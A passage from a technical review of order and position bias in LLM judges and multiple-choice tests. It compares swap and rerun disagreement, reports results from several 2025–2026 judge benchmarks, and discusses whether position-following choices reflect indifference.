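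swap disagreement = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂

mean rerun disagreement = ½[2p₁(1 − p₁) + 2p₂(1 − p₂)] = p₁ + p₂ − p₁² − p₂²

swap disagreement − mean rerun disagreement = p₁² − 2p₁p₂ + p₂² = (p₁ − p₂)²

In the worked example, the excess is (0.88 − 0.27)² ≈ 0.37. It is zero only when order doesn't change the judge's odds. The proof doesn't depend on the logistic model, and it also holds for averages. Over many comparisons, the mean excess is the mean of the squared differences in probability. If the judge can declare ties, the excess is half the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities of the three verdicts. Yorke's test of new instructions used the same subtraction, but changed the instructions instead of the order.

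Two calls in each order are enough to estimate the excess. The two calls in the same order give the rerun disagreement for that order, and the four pairs that take one call from each order give the swap disagreement. The estimate for a single comparison is very rough and can be negative, so it is useful only when averaged over many comparisons.

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran this kind of control on three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The judges ran on the researchers' own machines and always output the most probable token. On 100 pairs of answers, repeating the original order changed no verdicts, while reversing it changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. All four rates are below 50%, so the reversals alone could not have ruled out chance. The reruns nearly rule it out, because zero changes in 100 pairs is compatible with a true rate of at most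 about 3%, far below 19%. The researchers repeated only the original order, so the control assumes that the judges were equally consistent in the reversed one.

### How the test conditions change the excess

The same position bias produces a much smaller excess when one answer is clearly better. In the table, b stays at 1.5 while the content preference increases.

| Content preference d | P(X) when first | P(X) when second | Swap disagreement | Mean rerun disagreement | Excess |
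|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 68% | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 38% | 26% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.92 | 7.9% | 7.4% | 0.5% |

(The percentages are rounded separately.)

Ayyagari raises this problem about the swap check in the pilot study, where a steady preference for the better of the two Gemini models could have hidden a position effect. Claude Haiku 4.5's nearly equal rerun rates in the two orders do not rule out such an effect either. A judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time, regardless of content, disagrees with itself on 21% of reruns in both orders, even though swapping the order reverses its usual verdict. Ayyagari's main study always placed the reference answer first, so any position preference there would have shifted the win rates instead of averaging out.

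The excess also depends on temperature. If the judge replies with a letter straight away, the temperature T divides both d and b. In the worked example, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the excess from 37% to 74%. As T approaches zero, the judge almost always picks whichever option comes first, so the excess approaches 100%. Excess rates are therefore comparable only between tests at the same temperature.

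A zero-temperature test records only the most probable answer, so it can hide how likely the other answers were. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) describes a test in which the small model Phi-3-mini was asked whether a radiator gives off heat, light, solar or electrical energy. The researchers showed the options in four orders and took the most probable letter as the answer, which was A every time. In the three orders where "heat" was not at A, it still had a probability of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, against 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68 for the option at A. With sampling at temperature one, the model would have chosen "heat" in roughly a third to almost half of the runs in those orders.

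Some tests shuffle the answers before every run, as Yagubyan did. Two runs then have the same order about half the time, so their disagreement rate is midway between the mean rerun disagreement and the swap disagreement. In the worked example it is 49%, although chance alone would produce only 30%. A tester who records the order of each run can sort the runs by order afterwards and calculate the two rates separately.

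Yagubyan recommends repeating trials to counter random instability and randomising positions to counter order effects. Repeating trials in a fixed order can make an order effect worse. With a majority vote of five runs, the judge in the worked example would choose X about 99% of the time when X comes first and 12% when it comes second. Votes taken in opposite orders would disagree about 86% of the time, up from 68% for single runs.

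The calls also have to be independent. If the provider answers reruns with stored replies but generates a new reply to the reversed prompt, the reruns will look too steady and some random variation will look like an order effect. A model update between the two halves of a test would also look like an order effect, which is a reason to alternate the orders instead of finishing one before starting the other.

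### Why opposite biases disappear from an average

Many tests summarise position bias with a signed average, in which a lean towards the first position counts as positive and a lean towards the second as negative. If the first answer is always labelled A, this is the rate of A-A replies minus the rate of B-B replies. For a single comparison, it equals p₁ − p₂:

p₁(1 − p₂) − (1 − p₁)p₂ = p₁ − p₂

Suppose that on half of the comparisons, a judge picks X with probability 0.9 when X comes first and 0.3 when X comes second. On the other half, these probabilities are swapped. The signed differences are +0.6 and −0.6, so they average zero. The squared differences are both 0.36, so the excess is 36%. The judge favours neither position overall, but order strongly affects every comparison.

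Shaik and colleagues note that, on their measure, a verdict that changes when the option order is reversed may reflect a general preference for one position or an effect specific to that comparison.

Ok and colleagues show exactly how a pooled score combines two quantities in multiple-choice tests. They present each question in several orders, so that every option appears equally often in every position. If a model keeps choosing the same option, its answers are spread evenly over the positions. Any unevenness in the total must therefore come from questions on which the answer changes:

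unevenness of all answers = share of questions that change × unevenness among those questions

Unevenness here is the standard deviation of the shares that the positions receive. Suppose there are two options and one model changes its answer on 40% of questions, choosing the first position on 60% of those and the second on 40%. Its unevenness is 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04. Another model changes its answer on only 8% of questions but always chooses the first position on them, so its unevenness is also 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.04. Both models pick the first position in 54% of all calls, although one changes its answer five times as often as the other.

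The two quantities also changed separately when Ok and colleagues tested remedies on 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks. One remedy estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides that preference out of its probabilities. It spread the changing answers more evenly over the letters but barely reduced the number of questions whose answers changed. Another remedy combines the probabilities from an order and its reverse. With it, about a third of the questions whose answers had changed kept the same answer, although some settled on a wrong option.

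The formula applies to a test's recorded answers, whatever made them change. Sampled answers would have mixed the effect of order with random variation, so Ok and colleagues used only the most probable letter or deterministic decoding.

### Position or letter?

An apparent preference for a position may be a preference for its label, as with Claude-v1, which favoured the name "Assistant A". *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model may favour "A" because that token is more common in English text than "D", or may favour the last option because it read that one most recently. In the benchmark's test, the correct answer appeared at each of the four letters in turn, and some models avoided D. The test could not show whether they were avoiding the letter or the last position, because D was always last.

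To separate position bias from letter bias, the tester has to change the letters without moving the answers. Let b now stand for position bias alone and l for a bias towards the letter A. If X comes first and has the letter A, the judge picks it with probability s(d + b + l). If X comes second and has the letter B, the probability is s(d − b − l). An ordinary swap compares only these two cases, so it can measure b + l but not b or l alone. The table adds the two missing cases, again with d = 0.5.

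| Presentation of X | Position bias only (b = 1.5, l = 0) | Letter bias only (b = 0, l = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First, with letter A | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Second, with letter B | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| First, with letter B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Second, with letter A | 0.27 | 0.88 |

The top two rows are the ordinary swap, and they are identical for the two judges. The bottom two rows tell the judges apart.

Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, uses a simpler check. The judge compares the same pair of answers twice, with the labels A and B in one call and 1 and 2 in the other, and Ballı measures how often its choices agree. Low agreement suggests that the labels affect the choice. But the second call is also a new run, so this check needs a rerun control too. It could also miss a preference for whichever label comes first in its series, since both A and 1 do. Labeling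 the first answer B would avoid this.

### Estimating position bias from paired swaps

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, combine many swapped comparisons into one estimate of position bias for each judge. Their statistical model also allows for ties and for the errors of human raters. It uses θ for the content preference and β for the position bias, on a scale where d = 2θ and b = 2β. Log-odds are the logarithm of one probability divided by another. For X against Y, they are:

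- X first: 2θ + 2β
- X second: 2θ − 2β

Adding the two lines gives 4θ, and subtracting the second from the first gives 4β. Testing a single order gives only the sum θ + β, so a strong answer in a neutral position looks the same as an average answer in a favoured one.

Most judges return only a letter, not their log-odds, so BayesJudge must estimate their biases over many comparisons. It keeps 300 candidate sets of values for these biases. For each new comparison, it finds the content preference and tie tendency that best fit the human and model verdicts under each candidate. It then gives more weight to the candidates that explain the verdicts well. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, it draws new candidates from them and varies the values slightly.

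Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on 1,000 simulated comparisons, for which they had set the true biases. It estimated β as 0.01 for a judge whose true value was 0, and as 1.40 for a judge whose true value was 2.0. The method found the right direction but underestimated the strong bias by 30%. One possible reason is that it starts by assuming β is probably close to zero.

They then tested three commercial judges at temperature zero on pairs of news summaries from the SummEval dataset. A negative β means the judge favours the second position. The table also includes an original calculation as a rough check. In this model, the content preference θ cancels out of the odds of A-A against B-B, leaving e^(4β). β is therefore a quarter of the natural logarithm of the ratio of A-A pairs to B-B pairs.

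| Judge | A-A pairs | B-B pairs | β from these counts | β from BayesJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −0.58 | −0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −1.67 | −2.35 |

The two methods agree closely for GPT-4o-mini. Its β implies that it would choose the first of two equally good summaries about 24% of the time, excluding ties. Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favours the second position, but the strength of its bias is uncertain because it favoured the first position in only one pair.

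Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek as effectively unaffected by position because its β is close to zero. Yet DeepSeek chose different winners in the two orders on 106 pairs, picking the first position both times on 38 pairs and the second both times on 68. If these changes were due to chance alone, both outcomes would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur only about once in 200 tests. DeepSeek therefore seems to lean slightly towards the second position. That lean accounts for only some of the 106 changes. The rest could be random, or order could have pushed the verdict towards the first position on some pairs and the second on others. The test had no reruns, so it can't distinguish these explanations. The prompt also always called the first summary "Assistant A", so β combines any position bias with any preference for that name.

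## How strong are order effects in current models?

In studies from 2025 and 2026, swapping the order of two answers changed between 2% and about 82% of a judge's verdicts. The rate depends on the test as well as the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 changed about 4% of its verdicts on ordinary pairs of answers, but about 31% when the two answers differed only in where an advertisement appeared.

### Twenty-one judges on the same comparisons

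In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgements. They used three benchmarks: MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons judged by human experts, who could declare ties; JudgeBench, with 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness in areas such as mathematics and coding; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs in which one answer had been marked as better. The judges ran at temperature zero, with any built-in reasoning switched off or kept short, so the results may not hold for judges that reason at length before giving a verdict.

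On MT-Bench, the researchers measured position bias as how far the first answer's win rate was from 50% when every pair appeared in both orders. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Seventeen judges also judged the same MT-Bench and JudgeBench pairs three to five times with caching disabled, so the effect of swapping the order can be compared with the variation between reruns.

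Norman and colleagues report rerun reliability as Krippendorff's alpha. With three possible verdicts, the disagreement expected by chance can't exceed two thirds, so the rerun disagreement is at most (1 − alpha) × 2/3. We calculated the table's fourth column from that limit, assuming that each alpha compares runs with the options in the same order.

| Judge | Position bias | Rerun alpha, MT-Bench | Rerun disagreement, at most | Swap disagreement, MT-Bench | Swap disagreement, JudgeBench |
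|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.992 | 0.5% | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.988 | 0.8% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.932 | 4.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.977 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.888 | 7.5% | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 | 0.946 | 3.6% | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.960 | 2.7% | 7.4% | 14.6% |
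| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.958 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 2.2% |

Chance explains almost none of Qwen's changed verdicts on MT-Bench, but it could explain most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and Claude Opus 4.6's. MiniMax M2.7 changed 18.1% of its verdicts, nearly as many as Qwen, but its position bias was about a tenth as large. Even if chance caused 7.5 percentage points of that 18.1%, more than half of the changes would remain. Many of those probably come from order effects that favour the first answer on some pairs and the second on others, since such effects cancel out in the average position bias.

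The position-bias figures are hard to interpret as absolute sizes. If position bias is the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%, and the judge never declares a tie, it can't exceed half the swap disagreement. When the judge keeps its verdict on a pair, the answer shown first wins in exactly one of the two orders, so only changed verdicts can move the win rate away from 50%, and each changed pair moves it by half that pair's share of the total. For Qwen, the limit would be about 0.095, but the published figure is 0.192. The published figures would fit better if they were the share of pairs where the answer shown first won in both orders minus the share where the answer shown second did. Ties may also have affected them. The swap disagreement is a safer guide to how many verdicts depend on order.

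### Why a repeatable judge can still follow position

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a rerun alpha above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10. These results are compatible because a rerun keeps the answers in the same order, though Norman and colleagues call the combination the consistency-bias paradox. On MT-Bench, Qwen's results are close to those of a judge that always picks the first answer on 19% of pairs and judges the rest consistently by content.

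The researchers predicted that at least one judge would show this combination, but they made the prediction after testing the first groups of judges, which included Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the ten judges they tested afterwards met both thresholds.

They recommend that developers who find a rerun alpha above 0.95 also confirm that position bias is below 0.10. That check would catch a judge like Qwen but could miss one whose order effects cancel out. Claude Sonnet 4 passes, with an alpha of 0.960 and a position bias of 0.008. On JudgeBench, however, it changed 14.6% of its verdicts when the options were swapped, and variation between reruns can account for at most about four percentage points of that.

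### What agreement with people adds

A judge can agree with people by luck, so Norman and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with the benchmark labels using Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters that works much like alpha:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. As with alpha, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

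The correction matters for RewardBench because its standard loading code puts the better answer first in every pair. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 100%, but its kappa would be no better than zero, since agreement by chance would be just as high. Every judge, even a perfect one, would get a kappa of zero on data arranged this way because the labels never vary. The researchers therefore randomised the positions before testing.

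On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdicts most often, at 84.9%, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.511. All 21 judges showed a gap of 34 to 41 percentage points between the two figures. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can explain only a small part of it. If chance agreement were one third, as they suggest, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Ties are probably the larger cause. The percentage leaves out comparisons that people called ties, but kappa appears to include them, so it would fall when a judge picks a winner in one of those comparisons. RewardBench has no ties among its labels, and chance agreement there is about one half. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.898.

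Agreement on MT-Bench also does little to identify a judge that follows position. All 21 kappas fall between 0.376 and 0.511, and Qwen's 0.406 is only about 0.1 below the best. On JudgeBench, kappas range from 0.271 to 0.875, and Qwen's 0.289 is third from the bottom. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where its swap disagreement is also more than three times as high as on MT-Bench.

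JudgeBench can help estimate how many errors a swap test can find. When only one answer is correct, a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong in at least one of the two orders. Qwen changed 36.7% of its verdicts, so errors on those pairs make up at least 18% of its judgments across the two orders. In a separate run it got 35.5% of pairs wrong, which suggests that about half of its errors occur on pairs where the verdict depends on order. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives about a quarter. It makes most of its few errors in both orders, so swapping the answers can't reveal them.

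### Closer answers, more changed verdicts

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduces *SAGE*, a test that varies how close the answers are. Thirteen judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. In the easy set, the answers came from six models ranging from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the tiny Llama 3.2 1B. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The table shows results for six of the judges.

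| Judge | Changed verdicts, easy set | Changed verdicts, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 46.0% |

All thirteen judges were less consistent on the hard set, where the share of verdicts they changed rose from 7.2–27.9% to 25.0–57.3%. This would be expected if position bias stayed the same while the preference for one answer's content weakened. The increase doesn't depend on Gemini's writing style, since Qwen3-4B changed almost the same share of its verdicts (38.6%) when Qwen3-235B wrote the answers. The highest rate on the hard set was 81.5%, from Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model tested separately for comparison with judges trained from it.

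*SAGE* ran the judges at their default temperatures and did not subtract a rerun rate, so these figures include both order effects and chance variation. Ten repetitions of the whole test gave almost identical overall rates for two Qwen judges, though individual verdicts may still have changed between repetitions.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used even closer pairs. For each of 258 conversations, it inserted the same advertisement into the same answer at the front, early, late or at the end. Eight judges compared the versions on six criteria, with and without a label marking the advertisement as sponsored. Swapping the order of the two versions changed 31.4% of verdicts on average, ranging from 24.4% for Grok 4.1 to 44.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

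Three of these judges also appear in the study by Norman and colleagues. The last column shows the average of the results with and without the sponsorship label.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | Advertisement placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 24.5% |

GPT-5.4 was the least consistent of the three on the two general benchmarks and the most consistent on advertisements, so a model's swap disagreement on one kind of task is a poor guide to how well it will judge another. Closeness may not be the only reason for the difference, because the advertising prompt also asked for six verdicts in one reply. Ai and colleagues report no reruns, so the share of the 31.4% due to chance is unknown.

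### Ties can raise or lower the rate

A judge that is allowed to declare ties can change its verdict from a win to a tie, or the reverse, without switching to the other response. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve judges compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. On average, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. The last column below is the remainder after subtracting the other three.

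| Judge | Same verdict | First answer won twice | Second answer won twice | Tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.1% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 21.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41.9% | 18.8% | 4.3% | 35.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 64.8% | 15.0% | 4.2% | 16.0% |

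Counting every change gives an average swap disagreement of 35.2%, while counting only changes from one winner to the other gives 19.2% from the same data. The average is also weak evidence about recent models, because at least half of the twelve judges date from 2024. It covers only pairs on which a judge gave a readable verdict in both orders, which for Phi-4-mini was 54.6% of pairs.

Frequent ties can also make a judge look consistent. A judge that always declared a tie would never change its verdict, but it would be useless for choosing between answers. In the advertising study, when asked which version kept the answer more helpful, Gemini 3.1 Pro declared a tie on 91.1% of unlabelled comparisons and changed 12.3% of those verdicts after a swap. When asked which version read more naturally, it declared a tie on 2.4% and changed 35.1%.

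Ai and colleagues told judges to choose a tie whenever they were uncertain. The judges rarely did so when asked which version they preferred overall, with tie rates of at most 4.4%. Many then chose the other version when the order was swapped. If the judges had used ties as instructed, some of these changes might have disappeared.

Because of these differences, raw rates from different studies should not be ranked together. The 64.8% average from Mikhailov and colleagues is almost the same as GPT-4's 65.0% in the 2023 MT-Bench test, but the 2023 test used pairs in which one model wrote both answers, while the later study covers twelve judges, five criteria and seven languages. The match is a coincidence and does not show that judges have failed to improve. Comparing judges within one study is more informative, since they see the same pairs under the same rules.

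### Criteria, model size and direction

In the advertising study, the share of verdicts that changed depended almost as much on the criterion as on the judge. Judges changed about 25% of their verdicts on which advertisement was easier to notice and about 43% on which one they would be more likely to click. GPT-5.4 had the widest gap between criteria. With labelled advertisements, it changed 13.1% of its verdicts on overall preference but 51.6% on clicking. A judge that chose at random and declared ties as often as GPT-5.4 would change about 61%.

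This might suggest that order matters more when a criterion is subjective, but the results from Mikhailov and colleagues don't fit that pattern. They scored each verdict +1 if the first answer won, −1 if the second won and 0 for a tie, then averaged the scores over both orders. The average was +0.20 for relevance but only +0.06 for naturalness, one of the two criteria they consider most subjective. The two studies are hard to reconcile because they measured different things. The advertising study counted every change, whereas an average score can stay low because ties count as 0 and opposite biases cancel out. In both studies, the judge gave its verdicts on all the criteria in a single reply, so earlier verdicts may have influenced later ones.

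Judges also disagree with one another on subjective questions. Kassis (2026), in *MIMEO*, tested whether a file about a well-known expert changes an AI agent's answers, using Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 as judges. On 20 questions with an answer key, all four gave the agent with the file full marks. When asked whether the file improved the agent's advice, they differed widely, and the share of votes for the version with the file ranged from 17% with GPT-5.6 to 61% with DeepSeek V4. When judges had to name the expert behind an answer, Kassis shuffled the list of names because a fixed order can drive the results.

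Small models are often more sensitive to order, but size does not reliably predict sensitivity. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias among the 21 judges in the study by Norman and colleagues. But GPT-5.4-mini had a lower position bias than the full GPT-5.4 (0.013 against 0.083), although it changed slightly more verdicts on MT-Bench. On *SAGE*'s hard set, Qwen3-4B was more consistent than both Qwen3-30B and GPT-5 Chat.

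The direction of the bias also varies. In the advertising study, six of the eight judges favoured the second version on overall preference, Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first, and GPT-5.4 had no clear lean. Ai and colleagues estimated these leans with a model that also accounts for where the advertisement appears. Its order term, δ, is the change in log-odds from being shown first, like b in the logistic model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on labelled advertisements, δ was −0.87. If the two versions were equally good and it didn't declare a tie, it would choose the first with probability:

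1 / (1 + e^0.87) ≈ 0.30

The human annotators had a δ of +0.07 on the same comparisons, which corresponds to choosing the first version about 52% of the time.

### Can consistency measure a judge's quality?

Checking a judge against human verdicts is expensive, and people often disagree. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* argues that developers can assess judges by their consistency instead. A full *SAGE* run takes 19,500 judgements and costs less than $7 with a cheap model. The paper estimates that having people do the same work would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days.

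If a judge's verdicts conflict between the two orders, at least one of them is wrong. At least one verdict is also wrong if the judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, because no ranking fits all three. *SAGE*'s second measure is therefore the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. If the correct verdicts form a ranking, the judge has made at least this many errors.

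The second measure adds little to the first in practice. Every pair on which the two orders conflict needs at least one change, whichever ranking is used. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on an average of 25.0% of the 15 pairs for each hard question, which alone requires 3.75 changes. The reported total was 4.08, so only about a third of a change per question came from verdicts that formed cycles or otherwise didn't fit a single ranking.

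There is stronger evidence that more consistent judges are also more accurate. Across the thirteen judges, the rate of changed verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with errors on LLMBar, a benchmark with human labels and deliberately misleading answers, and 0.89 with errors on RewardBench 2. In the JudgeBench results from Norman and colleagues, the two judges that changed the fewest verdicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also had the highest kappas.

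These correlations come from judges of very different ability, and stronger models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Consistency is less helpful for choosing between judges of similar strength. On JudgeBench, GPT-5.4 changed 10.5% of its verdicts and Kimi K2.5 changed 12.1%, but GPT-5.4 had the lower kappa (0.606 against 0.720). A judge that always preferred the longer answer would do very well on both of *SAGE*'s measures. A high rate of changed verdicts is a good reason to reject a judge, but a low rate is weaker evidence in its favour.

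*SAGE* also gives a human baseline of 14.5% on the easy set and 33.2% on the hard set, both higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates. However, the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so the human figures measure disagreement between people, while the model figures measure how often one judge changed its own verdict.

### Order inside a rubric

Order can also affect judges that score a single answer. Xu and colleagues (2026), whom Mikhailov and colleagues cite, found that when a judge assesses several criteria together, the order of the criteria affects the scores.

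The order in which possible scores are listed could have a similar effect. A judge given descriptions of scores 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 is answering a multiple-choice question with five options. If it favoured whatever came first, it would give higher scores when the list started at 5 than when it started at 1. A developer can test for this by reversing the list, keeping each description with its number, and comparing the change in scores with the change between ordinary reruns.

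Developers can avoid effects from the order of criteria by asking about each criterion in a separate call. Mikhailov and colleagues found that when judges returned only verdicts, separate calls lowered their average score for agreement with people by only 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. When judges also had to explain each verdict, separate calls lowered the score by 3.0 points.

A fixed rubric can also make pairwise verdicts more consistent. In *SAGE*, judges that first wrote a rubric for each question and then used it for every pair had 16.1% fewer inconsistent verdicts. According to the paper, this is because judges otherwise apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question.

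### When the letter itself has a head start

In multiple-choice tests, an order effect may come from the option letters. Chujie Zheng and colleagues studied 20 models on three benchmarks in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023). They concluded that the main cause was a prior on the letters, meaning that a model gives some letters more probability than others regardless of which options they label. The models are now old, but the researchers' method, PriDe, is still a way to estimate such a prior.

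PriDe treats the probability of each letter as the product of two parts, followed by rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

probability of a letter ∝ prior for that letter × preference for the option it labels

To separate the two parts, the tester rotates the options so that each one appears once with every letter, then averages each letter's log probability over these orders. Because every letter has labelled every option, the options contribute equally to each average. Any remaining difference between the letters comes from the prior.

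Suppose there are two options, X and Y. The model gives A a probability of 0.8 when A labels X and 0.6 when A labels Y. The odds of A against B are therefore 4 in the first order and 1.5 in the second. Averaging the logarithms is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds:

√(4 × 1.5) ≈ 2.45

The prior favours A by about 2.45 to 1. In the first order, where X is option A, dividing the odds by this prior gives 4 / 2.45 ≈ 1.63 in favour of X. In the second order, where X is option B, the odds for A become 1.5 / 2.45 ≈ 0.61, which is again 1.63 in favour of X. After this correction, the model prefers X with a probability of about 0.62 in both orders, although its raw answer was A each time.

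PriDe estimates the prior on a small sample of questions and applies the average to the rest, so each remaining question needs one call rather than several calls to rotate its options. This works only if the prior is similar from question to question. Ok and colleagues found that almost as many answers change after such a correction as before it, which suggests a limit to the approach. Like an ordinary swap, the estimate also can't separate the effect of letters from the effect of positions.

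PriDe also needs the model's token probabilities, and Norman and colleagues report that most providers in their study don't make these available. A tester who can see only the chosen letters can still move the correct answer to each position in turn and compare the model's accuracy across positions.

This comparison can reveal less about a model whose average accuracy is high. If a model averages 98% across four positions, its accuracy in the worst position can't be below 92%, so even a strong preference for certain letters would have little visible effect. At an average of 60%, accuracy in one position could be zero. A model that averages 25% might be guessing evenly or always choosing A, but only the second would score 100% when the correct answer was at A and 0% everywhere else.

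## Does a choice that follows position mean there is no preference?

A model that replies A in both orders has picked a different option each time. One of those replies must be wrong if the question has a correct answer, but many choices don't have one. When a model is offered $3,000 or a car and picks whichever comes first, neither reply is wrong, and researchers disagree about what the two replies mean.

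A preference here is a regular pattern in a model's choices, whatever produces it. When a model's choice between the money and the car follows their position, the model may have no stable preference and be responding to the form of the question. Or it may be indifferent between these two options and use position to break the tie, while holding real preferences between other options. In either case, a tester cannot rank the money and the car from these replies. A tester could still trust the model's other choices if it is only indifferent between these two, but not if it has no stable preferences. Counting a changed verdict as a tie would be accurate for an indifferent model but would hide a failure in one without stable preferences.

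### The case for indifference

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer. The 500 states included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to reply with only A or B, and in most experiments the researchers sent each prompt ten times at temperature one. All the models date from before 2025, so the results matter here mainly for the argument they started.

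The best-known example comes from GPT-4o, which compared a car with three amounts of money.

| Money offered | Reply when money is A | Reply when the car is A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B | A | The car both times |
| $3,000 | A | A | Whichever came first |
| $10,000 | A | B | The money both times |

GPT-4o's choice between money and cars followed position only at the middle amount of money. If the model had been unable to compare the two, changing the amount should have made no difference. Mazeika and colleagues also looked at pairs on which a model did not clearly favour one option across both orders. In a random sample of five such pairs for each model, GPT-4o often favoured the letter A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Larger models had fewer such pairs. The researchers concluded that "always pick A" is a strategy models have learned for expressing indifference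 when forced to choose.

### What a better fit can show

Their main evidence comes from a utility model, which gives every option a number so that the preferred option in any pair has the higher one. This works only if the preferences are transitive, meaning that a model that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Since real choices vary from run to run, Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, in which each option's utility is a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ:

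P(choose X over Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If X has a mean of 1, Y has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that X wins 76% of the time. The researchers fitted the means and standard deviations to some of the comparisons, then used them to predict the ones they had held back.

If a model always replies A to a pair of options, a tester who uses only one order records a 100% preference for the option that came first. Averaging the two orders gives 50% for each option, which the utility model treats as indifference. Across a wide range of models, held-out predictions were markedly more accurate when the researchers averaged the orders.

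This is good evidence that the choices contain a ranking that position partly obscures, but much weaker evidence that the models are indifferent wherever position decides the reply. Averaging over both orders also helps when a position bias overrides a real preference. In the logistic model of content and position, a judge with a content preference of 2 for X and a position bias of 3 toward the first option picks X 99% of the time when X comes first and 27% when it comes second, an average of 63%. With no position bias, it would pick X 88% of the time. The average still puts X ahead, so it is a better basis for a ranking than either order alone, but it understates the strength of the preference.

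The car example is similarly ambiguous. At $3,000, GPT-4o might have been indifferent, or it might have had a mild preference that was weaker than its bias towards A. Testing more amounts would help. Assuming GPT-4o prefers $3,500 to $3,000, if it were exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it would choose $3,500 over the car. If it still replied A in both orders at $3,500, it could not be exactly indifferent at both amounts. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument and use it to distinguish indifference from a gap in someone's preferences, where neither option is better but the two aren't equally good either. A model that follows position over a wide range of amounts might have such a gap, or its position bias might be strong enough to hide its preferences throughout that range.

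### Following position when one option is clearly better

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, tested 30 models on a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most prompts also gave a time horizon by which the chosen option had to pay off. With a horizon of one to five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, so the choice had a right answer.

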